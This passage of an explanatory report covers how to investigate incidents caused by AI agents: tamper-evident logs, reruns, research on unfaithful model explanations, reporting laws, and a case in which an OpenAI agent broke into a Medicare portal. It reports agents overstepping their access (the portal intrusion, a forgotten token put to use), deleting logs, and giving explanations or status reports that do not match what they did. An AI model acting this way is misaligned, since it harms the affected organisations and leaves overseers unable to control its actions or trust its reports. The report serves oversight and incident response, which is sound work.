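A cloud provider's own log usually shows which identity sent a command and when. An investigator also needs to know what the agent had read, which rules applied and what the approver saw. The processor's entry for the third step might look like this:

| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,213, started 03:12:02, finished 03:12:04 |
| Request | "Restore payments at North", on-call engineer, 03:00 |
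| Delegation chain | On-call engineer, then incident agent, with the token's identifier and expiry time |
| Versions | Exact model version and settings, instructions version 31, permission policy version 112 |
| Information seen | One payment in four failing at North, room for 300 a second at South (monitoring system, 03:06). Full text stored separately |
| Tool call | Move 50 payments a second from North to South, step 3 of 5 |
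| Checks and approval | All six permission checks passed. On-call engineer approved the plan at 03:09 after 70 seconds, with a copy of the screen |
| Resulting state | North down from 150 to 100 payments a second, South up from 375 to 425 |

The "information seen" row matters most here because it shows investigators that the agent saw the wrong capacity figure. The record of the resulting state should come from the routing system, since the agent may report a change that never took effect.

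### Tamper-evident logs

The agent should not be able to write or alter these entries. An agent may delete old logs just to free space on a full disk, and an attacker who controls an agent will want to hide what it did. The program that checks permissions should write one entry before it runs a command and another afterwards, and store both in an account that the agent's credentials can't access.

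A tamper-evident log makes any later change detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Each entry's fingerprint h also covers the previous entry's fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 48,213, its fingerprint no longer matches the one built into entry 48,214. An intruder with full access to the log could recompute every later fingerprint in seconds, so the processor should send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside party, such as its auditor, every minute. The intruder could then change only the last minute's entries without leaving evidence.

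The log in Salfeld-Nebgen's proposed hub also keeps the signed evidence for each decision, so an outsider can apply the same policy to the same facts and check the result. The "governance receipts" of Kaul and colleagues record the delegation token's identifier and the version and fingerprint of the owner's rules, so they would show which rules applied that night.

A fingerprint cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded, such as a command that the agent sent with a forgotten token. The processor should therefore compare its log every day with the cloud provider's list of commands, and investigate any command that appears only in that list.

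### Cost and privacy

Storing full records is cheap for a firm of this size. If each of the agent's 2,105 actions a month produces five megabytes of text, a year's records take up about 126 gigabytes and cost less than $3 a month to store at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier. Searching records on a larger scale is expensive, with OpenAI spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Storing that much data would cost about $33,000 a day at the same assumed price.

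Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. If a hospital's agent reads patients' names in a log, a full record of its work creates another copy of those names that can leak. Removing the names first avoids this, but investigators sometimes need them as evidence, for instance if the agent confused two patients' files.

A hospital can keep the sensitive text in a separate encrypted store and put only the text's fingerprint in the permanent log, so that it can later delete the text without breaking the chain. The fingerprint should also cover a long random value that the hospital deletes with the text, because otherwise anyone could recover a nine-digit patient number by trying all billion possibilities.

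The hospital might keep the full text for six months and the rest of each entry for several years, unless an investigation or a law requires longer. Few people should have access to the text, and the hospital should log each time someone reads it.

### The order of an investigation

Investigators should first preserve the evidence. On the morning of the outage, the processor should suspend automatic deletion of its logs, copy the agent's machine, and ask the agent's vendor and the cloud provider in writing to keep their records. Restarting a server can destroy evidence in its memory, but while the whole service is down, each minute spent copying means another 48,000 failed payments. The processor should therefore copy one affected server and restart the others immediately.

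Investigators should next build a timeline showing when each fact became true, when the agent received it and when the agent acted on it. In this case, the patching agent switched off South's servers at 02:30, the monitoring system reported the wrong capacity at 03:06, and the third step ran at 03:12. Investigators should correct for differences between the systems' clocks and mark gaps as unknown instead of filling them with the most likely explanation.

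They can then repeat the events on a test copy, adding one safeguard at a time:

| Safeguard | Effect on this outage |
|---|---|
| Signed evidence about capacity | None, because the monitoring system would have signed the wrong figure |
| A second approver using the same screen | None |
| A limit of 100 payments a second per incident | Prevents it, but leaves 150 a second at North, where one in four fails |
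| A capacity figure that counts only servers that answer a test request | Prevents it |
| A health check after each step | Stops the move within a minute, after about 1,500 failed payments instead of 8.6 million |

Several safeguards can each be sufficient under this test, so it avoids the kind of argument over a single cause that followed the Cost Explorer outage. The processor should adopt both the better capacity figure and the health check, because the health check would also catch overloads with other causes.

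Each correction needs a named person, a deadline and a test that would fail if the correction were missing. For example, "The head of platforms will correct the capacity figure by Friday, and we will switch off two servers to check it" meets all three requirements, while "Improve monitoring" meets none of them.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

When investigators ask an agent why it acted, as the founder of PocketOS did, the model generates new text from the session's history. That text may repeat the history accurately and still be wrong about what led to the command.

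Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models towards wrong answers, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The models often followed the pattern, but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found a similar weakness in reasoning models. They put hints in questions and examined cases where a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

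The closest parallel to an agent explaining its actions afterwards comes from Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

These models are all old, and newer ones may explain their choices better. But investigators still can't tell whether a plausible explanation is accurate just by reading it. They can use it as a lead, though. For example, if the agent cites the capacity figure, they can test whether changing that figure changes the agent's choice.

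### Rerunning the model

Rerunning an agent with the same inputs may produce a different command. Models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, and turning that randomness off doesn't always make the output repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because a server processes requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes how it rounds numbers. Modified software made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly.

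The processor should therefore rerun the decision many times on a test copy. If the agent proposes the full move in 90 of 100 runs, the information it received probably explains the choice. If it never does in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The investigators should then correct the agent's input to show room for 125 payments instead of 300. If the agent now proposes a smaller move in nearly every run, the wrong figure affected its decision.

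Reruns work only while the old model is available, so the vendor's contract should guarantee access to it for some months after each update.

### Five reporting deadlines

The processor learns of the outage at 03:16 and classifies it as major at 05:30. By then, a critical service has been down for more than two hours, and failed payments equal nearly 10% of a normal day's total. They pass 10% at about 05:39. The outage affects all of the processor's merchants. The table assumes that the processor holds an EU licence and also does business in the United States. CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.

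| Law | In force? | When the clock starts | Deadline | This outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes, since January 2025 | When the firm classifies the incident as major, with a limit that runs from awareness | First notice within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness, an update within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the update | First notice by 09:30 on Tuesday |
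| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | Nothing from the processor, because DORA takes precedence |
| HIPAA | Yes | Discovery of a breach, or the day when reasonable diligence would have revealed it | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days | Nothing, unless the agent exposed health data |
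| CIRCIA | No | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Nothing yet |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not in practice until 2 December 2027 | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably nothing, since the agent isn't high-risk |

Under DORA, a firm that decides only after the first day that an incident is major has four hours from that decision to report it. NIS2 would apply if a cloud provider's own agent caused a similar outage. A complete failure of a cloud service for more than 30 minutes counts as a significant incident, so a provider that learned of it at 03:16 on Tuesday would have to send a warning within 24 hours, by 03:16 on Wednesday.

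HIPAA's notification rule covers improper access to or disclosure of health data, so a hospital whose records are only unavailable has no breach to report under it. If the processor did billing for an American hospital and its agent sent patients' details to a vendor without the necessary agreement, the processor would have to tell the hospital. The hospital would then have to tell the patients within 60 days. It would also have to tell the government, within the same 60 days if 500 or more people were affected.

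The CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026) and require them to keep incident records for two years (Poireault, *US*, 2026).

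Even then, CIRCIA may not cover an agent's mistake. National Law Review quotes a definition limited to events that jeopardise systems or information "without lawful authority", and the processor had authorised the routing change. The processor should check the definition's final wording before assuming that the mistake is or isn't covered.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU without undue delay.

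### The Medicare portal

Most of these deadlines depend on the organisation noticing that its own systems have failed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia had not deployed the agent and didn't notice the intrusion.

OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on Medicare's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament. This happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI has found no evidence that the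 agent saw any patient's records.

The portal stayed open to the same attack for 88 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, which its security team had documented by 12 August. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email of 10 September went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

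Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him concluding that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

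The first notice was also wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that they were accessed, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI's later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces in large part, says the model did retrieve credentials. An organisation that receives such a notice should replace any credentials within the agent's reach without waiting for the sender to finish its review.

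A 72-hour deadline from the day OpenAI knew would have cut about 26 of the 88 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew, and a company could delay its deadline by not looking for incidents. A rule like HIPAA's removes that advantage by counting from when reasonable diligence would have revealed the breach. OpenAI now monitors training in real time, Kwon said, and told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

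In November Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, which the government plans to legislate next year, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the recommendations are only for officials to "consider" such reporting, and they set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). For now, reporting by AI companies in Australia is voluntary.

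The processor could cause such an incident or be harmed by one. If its agent damages a bank's system, the processor should phone a named contact at the bank the same day, because an email may go unread. To protect itself from other firms' agents, it should have someone check its security inbox at all hours and keep records of incoming requests for at least six months. If Services Australia had kept its web logs for only 30 days, it would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account.

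### What public incident collections can show

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press coverage, so they contain the failures that someone noticed, disclosed and found worth writing about. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and the public knows the details of only some of these incidents. Victims also have reasons to stay quiet. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

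Counting entries in an incident collection can make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Suppose two vendors' agents each complete a million tasks. One vendor's agents cause 20 incidents, of which 10 become public, while the other's cause 50, of which 5 become public. The collection would list twice as many incidents for the safer vendor. Real collections also rarely record the number of tasks, so an operator can't use them to calculate the error rate it needs for its risk assessment.

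A single well-documented case is useful even when the failure rate is unknown. The PocketOS incident showed that an agent can find and use a forgotten token. The processor should test its own agent for each documented failure, for example by leaving a harmless fake token in a file and checking whether the agent tries to use it.

Mandatory reports would give better numbers, because every firm within a law's scope must report incidents above the same thresholds. But DORA's reporting form sorts causes into malicious actions, external events, process failures, system failures and human errors, and a firm could reasonably put an agent's wrong command under any of the last three. European regulators could fix this by asking on the form whether an AI agent proposed, approved or carried out the change that caused the incident.
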